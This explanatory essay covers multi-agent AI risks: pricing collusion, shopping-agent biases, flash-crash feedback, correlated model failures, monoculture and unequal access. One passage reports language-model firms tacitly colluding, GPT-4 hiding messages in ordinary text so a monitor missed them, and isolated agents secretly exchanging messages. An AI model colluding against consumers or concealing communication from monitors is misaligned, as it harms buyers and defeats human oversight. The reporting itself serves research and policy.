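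There is little field evidence on language models that set prices. Delta Airlines has announced that it uses generative AI for part of its domestic pricing, but Keppo and colleagues say such uses are too recent to have produced large-scale public data. The best evidence from a real market concerns older pricing algorithms, which became common at German petrol stations from 2017. According to Hammond and colleagues, Assad and colleagues found that margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices, rose by 28 per cent in places with two competing stations and by 9 per cent across all places with more than one. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28 per cent rise would add about 2 cents to the price.

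Margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted an algorithm, according to Keppo and colleagues' account of the same research. A regulator who tested the first station to adopt one would therefore have found no harm. The harm appeared when the second station adopted one too, but testing that station's algorithm alone would also have missed it.

Companies can also collude by dividing a market between them. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of firms run by language models decide how much of several products to make. A firm that concentrates on one product and leaves another to its rival can charge more for the product it concentrates on. Across six pairings of models, they found severe collusion in 50 per cent of the 90 runs without any rules. A written ban in the prompt did not reliably reduce collusion, but a system that enforced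 penalties cut the figure to 5.6 per cent. In tests by Keppo and colleagues, however, GPT-5-mini did respond to instructions to avoid collusion. Such an instruction may therefore help, but deployers can't count on it.

None of this requires agents to exchange messages. If they can, monitoring the messages may not be enough. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which GPT-4 hid messages in ordinary-looking text. In 26 per cent of cases, the message got through and an equally capable monitor missed it. Attempts to isolate agents may also fail. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages during a test.

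### When assistants do the shopping

Assistants that act for buyers could make markets work better. A restaurant's website may not say whether it has free parking, and few people will phone 20 restaurants to ask, but an assistant can ask them all. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Assistants for up to 100 synthetic customers searched for restaurants or building contractors, asked questions, received offers and paid. Other agents represented up to 300 synthetic businesses.

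The customer's gain was the value of the order minus the price, and an order had value only if it included everything the customer wanted. If the dishes usually cost $20, for example, the researchers would value them at twice that, so a suitable meal for $18 would produce a gain of $22. A $15 meal at a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer wanted would have no value, so the customer would lose $15.

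With ordinary keyword search, assistants running on the leading commercial models did better than picking the cheapest restaurant that served the right dishes. When each assistant received the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible combined result for all customers.

Giving the assistants more choice made the results worse. When the number of search results in the restaurant market rose from three to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on the longer list. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the assistants started more conversations with unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor offers because they came early.

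All the models had a strong bias towards the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave businesses an advantage 10 to 30 times greater than offering better quality did. If most assistants shopped like this, a restaurant would benefit more from replying a second sooner than from improving its food. Its competitors would then have to reply faster too, and customers would gain nothing.

Unlike with the shopkeepers' problem, each deployer has a reason to fix this one on its own. An assistant that waits for several offers and compares them gets its user a better meal, even if no other assistant waits. A test of a single assistant could also reveal the bias if the tester varied the order of the offers. These were models from 2025, and newer ones may choose better.

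Sellers and platforms may learn to exploit whatever biases remain. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research by Affonso (2026) on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform and its sellers independently learn strategies that complement each other at the expense of customers who use shopping agents. For example, a platform might learn to deliver certain restaurants' offers first, and those restaurants might learn that they can charge more, without either needing to know what the other is doing.

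### Runaway reactions

Tacit collusion keeps prices steady, but programs that react to one another can also make them unstable. Suppose that whenever a share price falls by 1 per cent, trading programs sell, and their sales push the price down by a further g per cent. They react to that fall too, and so on. An initial fall of 1 per cent eventually becomes

1 + g + g² + g³ + ... = 1/(1 − g) per cent

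This is positive feedback, where "positive" means that a change reinforces itself, not that the result is welcome. Suppose each program adds 0.001 to g. With 500 programs, g is 0.5 and the price falls by 2 per cent in total. With 900, g is 0.9 and the price falls by 10 per cent. With 1,000, g reaches 1 and the price keeps falling until something interrupts it.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices began to fall sharply at 2.32 pm. By 2.47 pm, about one trillion dollars of market value had disappeared. The fall stopped only when a circuit breaker paused trading, and prices recovered most of their losses within another 20 minutes. Trading volume during the crash was almost eight times that at the same time the day before.

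Gabriel and colleagues note that many experts have blamed automated trading for this "flash crash". Hammond and colleagues cite later research which concluded that high-frequency trading programs didn't cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. If so, the crash is evidence that programs can amplify a fall that began for other reasons. Their speed also leaves people little time to intervene when a price collapses within minutes.

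Even two simple programs can produce a runaway reaction. In 2011, two sellers' pricing programs on Amazon responded to each other until both had priced a biology textbook at about $24 million. This could happen if one program always charged 1 per cent less than its rival and the other always charged 25 per cent more. Each round would multiply the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or 1.2375, so a $50 book would pass $24 million after 62 rounds. A tester who checked each program against a fixed rival price of $50 would see prices of $49.50 and $62.50, and would approve both programs.

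In these cases a pause or a correction can restore the old prices, but some changes are harder to undo. Suppose that people in a neighbourhood lend one another tools. Each gets £2 worth of satisfaction a month from lending, plus up to £5 worth of goodwill, depending on how many of the others lend. When everybody lends, each gets £7 worth of benefit, and dealing with requests is £6.90 worth of trouble, so they carry on. Then some neighbours' assistants start asking to borrow things more often, the trouble rises to £7.10, and everyone stops lending.

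If the assistants go back to asking as rarely as before, nobody starts lending again, because someone who lends while the others don't gets only £2 and the trouble still costs £6.90. A 20p increase in the cost ended the lending, but the cost would have to fall by more than £5 to revive it. This is hysteresis, in which undoing a change takes a larger reversal than the change itself. Real neighbours differ, so the lending would probably fade more gradually, and they could talk and agree to start again.

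Gabriel and colleagues cite research suggesting that human cooperation may work like this. If so, monitoring assistants and withdrawing those that cause trouble could come too late, since the old habits might not return. But feedback can also be useful. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that assistants could help people find new ideas, which would then become training data for better assistants.

### From trading programs to personal assistants

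The arguments about incentives apply to any software that pursues its user's goals, but the sizes of the effects don't generalise. A price rise of 22 per cent between two DeepSeek agents is weak evidence of what shoppers will pay. Tacit collusion depends on a few sellers competing repeatedly and seeing one another's prices. A shopper's assistant may buy headphones from a shop only once, so it is more likely to pay a collusive price than to help set one.

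Shopping assistants might even weaken collusion. If they compare offers from five shops where people used to compare two, the market becomes more like the one in which Keppo and colleagues found prices only 3 per cent above the competitive level. Faster sellers' software would strengthen collusion. In the headphones example, a shop that cuts its price gains £100 because its rival takes a day to respond. If the rival responds within an hour, the gain lasts only an hour, and the shop has much less reason to cut its price.

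Runaway reactions require programs that act on the same signal without waiting for a person. An assistant that asks its user to approve every payment is much slower than a trading program. But users may approve routine decisions in advance, and the assistant may not need approval to send messages or make bookings. Darius and colleagues describe a scenario for an electricity grid in which trading agents behave as a herd and make the energy market volatile. The scenario helps identify risks but is not evidence of how often they occur.

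Hammond and colleagues warn that "hyper-switching", in which assistants keep moving their users to better offers, could lead to a run on bank deposits. Many people leave their savings in accounts that pay little interest because moving is a nuisance, and banks rely on that money staying put. An assistant could earn its user an extra £50 a year by moving £10,000 to an account that pays half a percentage point more. If millions of assistants did so in the same week, a sound bank might have to sell assets at a loss to pay depositors, and news of its losses would give other assistants a reason to move their users' money too. Asking each user for approval might not stop this, because someone who hears that a bank is in trouble has good reason to say yes.

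## Failures that strike many assistants at once

Assistants can also fail together without reacting to one another, because they depend on the same model or the same service. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a company whose loan-approval chatbot fails 1 per cent of the time. A few employees can take over when it fails, as long as the failures come one at a time.

Suppose a lender runs 100 of these chatbots, one for each branch, for 2,000 hours a year. Each is out of action for 1 per cent of that time, and one employee can do the work of one chatbot. If the failures are independent, one chatbot is down on average. The number down, X, exceeds five with probability

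P(X > 5) = 1 − Σ C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100−k) ≈ 0.05 per cent

where the sum runs from k = 0 to k = 5. That is about one hour a year, so five employees are enough.

Now suppose every failure comes from a fault in a model that all 100 chatbots share. Each is still down 1 per cent of the time, so the average number down is still one. But all 100 are down together for 20 hours a year, and the five employees can cover only five branches.

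Someone who tested any one chatbot would measure the same 1 per cent in both cases, however long the test lasted. The cases differ in how widely the number of failures varies. For N chatbots that each fail with probability p, the variance of that number is

Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two chatbots. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Here the standard deviation, a measure of the usual distance from the average, is about one chatbot when ρ is 0 and ten when ρ is 1.

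Even a small risk of shared failure matters. Suppose the chatbots fail independently about 0.9 per cent of the time, and a shared fault stops them all another 0.1 per cent of the time. Each one's failure rate is still about 1 per cent and ρ is only about 0.1, yet the lender loses every chatbot for about two working hours a year. If each hour carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a shared failure, a manager who watched all 100 chatbots for a month of 160 working hours would have an 85 per cent chance of never seeing one.

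Shavit and colleagues point out that this rarity makes it hard for a worried employee to justify the cost of more staff. Full cover would take 95 more people, who would have almost nothing to do for the other 1,998 hours. Over time, people may also lose the skills they would need to take over.

### What separate deployments have in common

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) treats the dependence of many businesses on a handful of model providers as a single point of failure. A provider can also change many customers' risks at once by retiring a model they rely on. The paper adds that the danger is smaller when a provider offers several families of models that fail in different ways.

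Deployments that use different models may still share a weakness. Malicious prompts written to corrupt one language model can also work on others trained on similar data. Biases in shared training data can also affect every assistant, for example by leading them all to leave the same news article out of their recommendations. All of them also need electricity and an internet connection, so an outage can stop many at once.

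One provider's mistake can disrupt many organisations at once, as an accident with ordinary software showed. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. Microsoft estimated that it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost the use of their systems. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but many of the crashed machines couldn't download a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Each organisation had staff to fix individual computers, but too few to fix nearly all of them on the same morning.

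The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that errors can spread between AI agents, but describes the evidence of multi-agent failures in deployed systems as limited.

### Rejected by every lender

Systems can also fail together by making the same mistake about the same person. Suppose 100,000 people who would repay a loan each apply to five lenders, and each lender wrongly rejects 10 per cent of them.

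| Good applicants | Lenders' errors are independent | Lenders share one model |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by any given lender | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Rejected by at least one lender | about 41,000 | 10,000 |
| Rejected by all five lenders | 1 | 10,000 |

Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject 10 per cent of applicants. If their errors are independent, all five wrongly reject only 0.001 per cent of applicants (0.1⁵), but if they share a model, all five reject the same 10 per cent. A regulator who examined the lenders one at a time would find the same error rate in both cases.

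This is an example of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical plants. The shared model spares about 31,000 people any rejection, but a first rejection usually harms an applicant much less than the last one.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring this kind of harm by examining all the systems a person might encounter. The results go in a table with a row for each person and a column for each system, with a 1 wherever the system's output for that person is wrong. The average of a column is the error rate that an ordinary test measures. A row of all 1s is called a "systemic failure" and means that every system fails that person.

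"Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes" examined commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. On one set of recordings of spoken digits, three speech-recognition systems had error rates of 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 per cent. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7 per cent of the recordings (0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472), but they failed together on 12.9 per cent. Shared training need not explain the whole difference, because some recordings may be harder than others.

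Improving one system did little to help the people whom all the others failed. When a system improved from one year to the next, cases that the other systems had also got wrong made up 27 per cent of the errors it could have corrected but, on average, only 10 per cent of the errors it did correct. A developer could therefore report a real gain in accuracy while the number of systemic failures hardly changed.

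The best field evidence comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4 million job applications that one company, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position used the results to recommend them or not. Of those who applied for four positions, 10 per cent were recommended for none of them. The figure would have been about 3 per cent if each position had independently rejected 42 per cent of applicants, the average share. Of those who applied for ten, 4 per cent were recommended for none.

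For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants rejected everywhere was about what you would expect if the companies had decided independently.

The pymetrics models were not language models, and they often shared an applicant's game results as well as a vendor. Applicants could take the games only once every 330 days, so one poor performance could count against them with several employers. The data also don't show how many of the rejections were mistakes. But when the researchers had 495 of the models assess a sample of 939 applicants, every applicant received recommendations from at least 52.

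### Different models, same mistakes

Buying from different companies may not solve the problem, because their models can make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models on one leaderboard answered multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models tended to share errors even when they came from different companies.

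More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The factor 1 + (N − 1)ρ from the chatbot example then gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information about an average error rate:

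N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ] = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

As the number of judges grows, the number of independent judges they are worth approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Even a thousand such judges would be worth fewer than two independent ones. Adjusting for how hard smaller models found each pair barely changed the correlation, though hard questions might explain some of it. Hossain and colleagues don't identify the cause.

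One possible cause is post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text-predicting model into a useful assistant. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had models from ten providers choose which of two applicants to interview. The share of applicants rejected by all ten rose from 5.6 per cent before post-training to 17.3 per cent after it. Some of this agreement is welcome, because post-training made the models better at recognising relevant qualifications. But it also made eight of the ten less likely to pick older applicants.

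These studies used test questions and simulated decisions, so they don't show how often deployed assistants fail the same person. But they undermine the assumption that a second model provides an independent check. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, fewer than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

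### When a better algorithm leads to worse choices

The harm discussed so far comes from errors. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that when employers share a hiring algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own method and nothing unexpected happens.

In a simplified version, two employers each hire one person from a long list that includes one outstanding candidate, choosing in random order. Each employer's own method ranks her first 50 per cent of the time, independently of the other's. A shared ranking puts her first 70 per cent of the time. Whenever either kind of ranking doesn't put her first, it puts her near the bottom, and an employer who uses it won't hire her. The table shows one employer's chance of hiring her.

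| | Other employer uses its own method | Other employer uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| This employer uses its own method | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| This employer uses the shared ranking | 52.5% | 35% |

Each employer does better with the shared ranking, whatever the other does. But when both use it, one of them hires her only 70 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if both had used their own methods, because the shared ranking gives her one chance instead of two. Like the shopkeepers who wouldn't pay for street lighting, the employers each choose what is best for themselves and together end up worse off.

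The theorem depends on two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must on average be better than its second. Second, the employer who chooses second must do better when the employer who chooses first has a less accurate ranking. Even then, the harm disappears if the shared algorithm is accurate enough. In this example, both employers do better by sharing once the ranking puts the best candidate first more than 75 per cent of the time.

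### Herding in finance

In financial markets, a shared model could make many firms sell at once, as banks did in 2008. Suppose 100 investment funds use assistants to read news from central banks. If each of ten models is used by ten funds and one model misreads an announcement, ten funds sell by mistake and the other 90 are free to buy. If all 100 funds use the model that misreads it, they all try to sell and none of them buys. The fall in prices could then set off the feedback loops that drove the flash crash.

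The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned in November 2024 that widespread use of common AI models and data could make trading, lending and pricing more correlated. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that agents trained on overlapping data may converge on similar strategies without collaborating. It also points out that the tools authorities use to protect the whole financial system are designed for human failures, not for failures that arise between agents.

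Investors usually reduce risk by spreading their money, because a loss on one investment is unlikely to coincide with losses on all the others. That doesn't protect them from a fault in a model that every fund uses. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) concludes from a mathematical analysis that adding more agents on the same model can't remove the shared part of the risk. Its numbers are illustrative, not real market data. Concern about herding among AI agents rests on this reasoning and on experience with older trading programs, not on a recorded crash.

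### When a shared model is the better choice

One advantage of a shared model is that its developer can correct a fault for everyone at once. Suppose each of 100 deployments has a 1 per cent chance a day of revealing a fault in its model. If each has its own model and its own fault, a fault takes an average of 100 days to find. If they all share one model, the average falls to less than two days, and one correction fixes all 100 deployments.

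Sending a correction to everybody works if people notice the fault and the correction undoes the harm. People notice when a chatbot stops working, but a good applicant whom a model wrongly rejects may never learn of the mistake. The system that delivers corrections can also spread a new fault to everybody, as CrowdStrike's did. Developers can reduce that risk by sending an update to a few customers first.

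Sharing a model may also be worthwhile if the shared model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the five lenders could share one that wrongly rejects only 1 per cent of good applicants. Wrong rejections would fall from 50,000 to 5,000, but all five lenders would reject the same 1,000 people, compared with one person rejected by all five when the lenders made independent errors. Whether sharing is better depends on how much worse it is to be rejected by every lender than by one.

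Full independence is also an unrealistic standard. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that human decision-makers share prejudices and information. Toups and colleagues compared skin-disease diagnoses and found that dermatologists were more likely than AI models to be all right or all wrong about the same image. The invented job applications gave the opposite result, with employers' decisions close to independent. A shared model may therefore make little difference in one field and a large difference in another.

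Hedden and Raghavan also argue that monoculture doesn't increase the number of people without a job. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will miss out however the employers choose. This argument depends on the number of places being fixed, so it doesn't apply to the lenders, who could lend to more of the good applicants if they recognised them. Even with a fixed number of jobs, the same ten people might miss out every year if the algorithm never changed, although employers do revise their algorithms.

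When the number of jobs is fixed, a shared model can even help applicants. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, successful applicants got jobs they liked more when every employer used the same model, because an applicant wanted by one employer could choose among several. Sending many applications also helped less. Someone who sent 30 was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when employers ranked applicants at random.

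Using a wider variety of models can reduce accuracy. On the 400 pairs of responses, adding smaller models to a group of six leading ones doubled the independent information, but a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models from different companies. Variety improved accuracy on a harder set of 300 pairs, where the leading models were weaker. The mixed group was right 71.3 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the three leading models.

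Another option is to combine many methods into a single shared algorithm. In simulations by Hedden and Raghavan, employers who shared a ranking that averaged all their separate estimates hired better people than employers who each used their own estimate. But someone has to pay for the separate data and models. The employers would also still reject the same people, and if the service failed, they would all lose the ranking at once.

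A deployer can protect itself from an outage more cheaply by keeping a second provider's model in reserve. If each provider is down 1 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both are down together 0.01 per cent of the time, or 12 minutes in the lender's 2,000 hours. A second model helps less with mistakes, because different companies' models often make the same ones. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, suggest a way to choose a better backup. They compared pairs of models, drawn from 38, by how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to both models' answers. After allowing for chance, the pairs with the least in common shared about half as many wrong answers as the pairs with the most. The relationship was modest once they controlled for the models' ability and the meaning of their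 answers.

A backup can also fail when everybody needs it at once. Suppose two providers each serve half of all deployments and have room for 25 per cent more traffic. A deployer that tests its backup while both providers are running normally will find it works. But if one provider fails and all its customers switch to the other, demand there doubles, and it can handle only 62.5 per cent of the requests. The customers who were already using the working provider would then lose service too.

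## Unequal access to assistants

When one of two model providers fails and the other can handle only 62.5 per cent of the requests, the working provider has to choose whose requests to handle. It will probably put paying customers first, so most of the shortage will fall on people with free accounts. This is an example of differential access, which means differences between people in whether they have an assistant, how good it is and how many they can run.

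### No assistant, a worse one or a harmful one

Gabriel and colleagues distinguish three situations. In the first, some people have a useful assistant while others have none, perhaps because it costs too much or is open only to members of an institution. For example, a school-leaver whose assistant helps with application essays may get into a better university than one who writes alone. But people without an assistant aren't always worse off. If a scientist's assistant speeds up the search for a drug, patients benefit whether or not they have an assistant.

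Other people have an assistant that works less well. The free version may be slower or lack some tools, the internet connection may be poor, or the assistant may not understand how its user speaks. Gabriel and colleagues discuss a 2021 study by Mengesha and colleagues, in which some speakers of African American Vernacular English changed the way they spoke to get better results from voice assistants. This also hides the fault from the developer, whose records show a successful request.

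People who have to use an assistant that harms them are the worst off. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of welfare claimants who must deal with an automated assistant instead of a caseworker. If the assistant misreads a claim, the claimant may lose money and have nobody to ask why.

It also matters who experiences the failures. Suppose an assistant fails at 5 per cent of requests, and each user makes 20 requests a year. If the failures are random, users average one failure a year each. But the overall rate would also be 5 per cent if the assistant failed at all 20 requests from the one user in 20 whose dialect it can't understand, and at none from anyone else.

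### When refusing becomes costly

People who dislike assistants can avoid them as long as there is another way to get things done. Gabriel and colleagues argue that avoiding a technology stops being a free choice once it becomes part of the infrastructure. In India, people need Aadhaar, an identity system based on face, iris and fingerprint scans, to receive government benefits. In 2023, migrants at the United States border who didn't use a government app called CBP One faced a higher bar for claiming asylum. People for whom such a system works badly can suffer the same penalty as people who refuse to use it.

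Assistants could become compulsory in practice without anyone deciding they should be. Suppose a council's telephone line costs £200,000 a year to run and takes 50,000 calls, or £4 a call. Nine in ten callers then switch to assistants that use the council's website. They get quicker answers and do nothing wrong, but the cost of each remaining call rises to £40. The council closes the line to save money, and the people who made the remaining 5,000 calls must find an assistant or go without help.

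An office that responds to a flood of assistant-written requests with longer forms puts people without assistants under the same pressure.

### Availability, quality and quantity

*Agentic Inequality* (2026), by Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues including Gabriel and Hammond, examines these disparities more closely. The paper's term "agentic inequality" refers to the gaps in power and results that could open up when some people have no AI agent, or have worse or fewer agents than others.

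Access to an agent depends on whether it is on sale and legal where a person lives, and on whether that person can afford it, understand it and use it in their own language. A working agent needs a model, the software around that model and connections to other services, and the last two are harder to get than the model.

An assistant's quality includes its knowledge, reasoning, speed, reliability, tools and disposition. These can vary separately, so a cheap assistant might reason as well as an expensive one but be unable to connect to a hospital's booking system. Speed matters most when the first assistant to commit wins. The best disposition depends on the job, since an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and access to tools to matter most for inequality.

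Several cheap assistants can outperform one premium assistant if they work in different ways. Suppose a cheap assistant has a 30 per cent chance of finding an error in a complicated tax bill, and a premium one has a 60 per cent chance. If five cheap assistants search independently, the chance that at least one finds the error is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. If all five look in the same places, the chance is still 30 per cent. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which the benefit of adding agents fell steeply when the agents were alike. The greatest advantage therefore goes to people who can run many different assistants.

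People also differ in how much they depend on an assistant. Someone who has no accountant to give a second opinion on the tax bill may have to trust whatever the assistant finds. In Sharp and colleagues' account, dependence makes the other differences matter more, because people with few alternatives suffer most from a wrong answer or an outage.

### Lawyers, brokers and trading programs

Sharp and colleagues argue that agents differ from earlier technologies because they act as delegates. A person with 50 agents is more like a manager with a staff than like someone with a better spreadsheet, who still does the work. Agents also compete directly when they negotiate or bid against one another, so the result may depend more on whose agents are better than on the people involved.

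People have long used unequal delegates. A company with 20 lawyers has an advantage over an opponent with one. Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that societies tolerate large disparities in access to legal and financial advice, and they leave open whether agents should meet a stricter standard. Assistants differ from lawyers mainly in cost. Even a rich driver has no good reason to hire a lawyer at £200 an hour to contest a £30 parking charge, but an assistant could contest it for a few pence. Inequality between delegates could therefore spread to disputes too small for lawyers, but people who could never afford a lawyer would also get some help.

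A broker's interests can differ from the client's. An estate agent on a 1.5 per cent commission earns only £150 more if a house sells for an extra £10,000, so may prefer a quick sale to a high price. The provider of an assistant sold for a monthly fee doesn't have that incentive, but may have others. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* warns that users can't see whether an agent has found the best offer or has a reason to promote sponsored products.

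Trading programs are the closest precedent. They act for their owners in large numbers, compete directly and react faster than people can. So the two features that Sharp and colleagues emphasise aren't new, even in combination. But AI assistants would affect much more of people's lives. A saver can stay out of high-speed trading by buying shares and keeping them for 20 years, but most people can't avoid looking for a job or somewhere to live.

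### Gains at nobody's expense, and gains at somebody's

If an assistant teaches its user Spanish, the gain is absolute, because nobody else's Spanish gets worse. Other gains are positional, meaning they depend on being ahead of other people. The economist Fred Hirsch wrote about positional goods in 1976.

Suppose 100 people apply for a flat and the landlord will choose one. Suppose also that an application written by an assistant is three times as likely to be chosen as one written without an assistant. The table shows how each person's chance depends on how many applicants have an assistant.

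| Applicants with an assistant | Chance for each of them | Chance for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 0.98% |
| 50 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 99 | 1.01% | 0.34% |
| 100 | 1% | – |

The first person to get an assistant nearly triples her chance, while each of the other 99 loses only 0.02 percentage points. Once 99 people have one, they are hardly better off than when nobody did, but the one person without an assistant has lost two thirds of his original chance and needs an assistant to regain it.

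When everybody has an assistant, each new learner of Spanish adds to the total benefit. In the competition for the flat, universal access is fair but produces no more flats. If each assistant costs £20 a month, the 100 applicants together spend £2,000 a month, and still only one of them gets the flat.

Many uses combine gains that come at someone else's expense with gains that don't. A nurse who uses an assistant to find a vacancy in her speciality may get a job that another nurse wanted, but patients gain if she is better suited to it. Helping someone claim a benefit they are owed takes nothing from other claimants, unless the budget is fixed.

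### Bargaining with a weaker agent

Bargaining also combines the two. A sale can make both people better off, but every extra pound the seller gets comes from the buyer.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents haggle over electronics, vehicles and property with real retail prices. They gave the buyer's agent a budget and the seller's agent a wholesale cost estimated by a language model. They tested nine models in both roles, then compared deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger negotiators, with deals in which one side used a weaker model.

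Buyers with a weaker agent paid about 1 to 2 per cent more, and sellers with one received about 7 to 14 per cent less, or 9.5 per cent on average. These figures are for the price, so the percentage loss of profit would be larger. For example, a seller with costs of £80 who accepts £90.50 instead of £100 loses nearly half the profit. Because the average payment was about $1.4 million, expensive property dominates the results, and they may be a poor guide to cheaper goods.

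Some of the weaker agents also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, went over the buyer's budget 11.8 per cent of the time, compared with 2.2 per cent for GPT-4.1. Overspending was more common when the buyer had a small budget. Other agents told the seller the buyer's budget early on and then accepted more than the advertised price.

Such blunders may become rare as cheap models improve. In the simulated supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), one side accepted a loss in 22.4 per cent of the deals made by the least capable models, 0.6 per cent of those made by mid-range models, and none of those made by the most capable. But an agent can avoid every loss and still get less for its user than a better agent would.

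These were simulations, so they had no real customers who could notice a bad deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) involved real people and their own belongings. In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, interviewed 69 of its employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and gave each an agent to do it for them. The agents traded in four parallel markets. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

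For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The average price was about $20, so the differences were 12 to 13 per cent. The same buyer got one broken folding bicycle for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic cautions that the price estimates may be too high if Opus agents also found better opportunities to trade.

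People who had Haiku didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

That suggests people don't notice such losses, but the evidence is not strong. A split of 17 to 11 could easily arise by chance whether people had no preference or mostly preferred Opus. Goods and money changed hands in only one market, where everyone had Opus, so nobody actually sold a bicycle for $38. People might be more likely to notice a loss of their own money.

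### Knowing what to tell an agent

Two people using the same model can also get different results. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would bargain over a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could find a similar car for $22,000, so any price in between would benefit both. Participants' bonuses rose with their agents' share of the $4,000 difference.

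Measured personal characteristics explained about 17 per cent of the variation in results, and the instructions explained 63 per cent. Better models made "not much of a difference". According to Bronevetsky's summary of the talk *Agentic Interactions* (2026), people who bargained in person most often split the gain equally, while the agents' results varied widely. The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026) calls the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and suggests it could be a new source of inequality.

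*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment, along with those of Zhu and colleagues and Anthropic, as early evidence that people with ill-equipped agents lose out. The used-car experiment supports a slightly different conclusion, because it mainly compared instructions rather than strong and weak models. If fluency matters, people will get different results even when they all have the same assistant.

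Anthropic found almost the opposite. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices after controlling for the seller's asking price, while the choice of model did. The results may differ because of how people gave their instructions. Participants in the used-car experiment wrote a full strategy and could test it as often as they liked. Anthropic's employees talked to Claude for less than ten minutes, and the company turned each person's answers into instructions for their agent. An assistant that asks its user good questions might therefore remove some of the advantage of being good at writing instructions.

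### Who has an assistant now

About 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay for it, or one in 12, according to OpenAI. ChatGPT Plus costs $240 a year, which is 0.4 per cent of an income of $60,000 but 10 per cent of an income of $2,400. Many people with free accounts may not want the extra features, so the share who pay is only a rough guide to how many can afford to.

The evidence by country is more encouraging. Citing a 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues, Sharp and colleagues report that ChatGPT use has grown rapidly in low- and middle-income countries, far more than use of earlier AI tools that required more technical skill. They attribute this partly to its use of ordinary language. But rapid growth doesn't necessarily close the gap between countries. If use rises from 2 to 8 per cent of the population in a poor country and from 40 to 50 per cent in a rich one, it quadruples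 in the poor country, but the difference widens from 38 to 42 percentage points.

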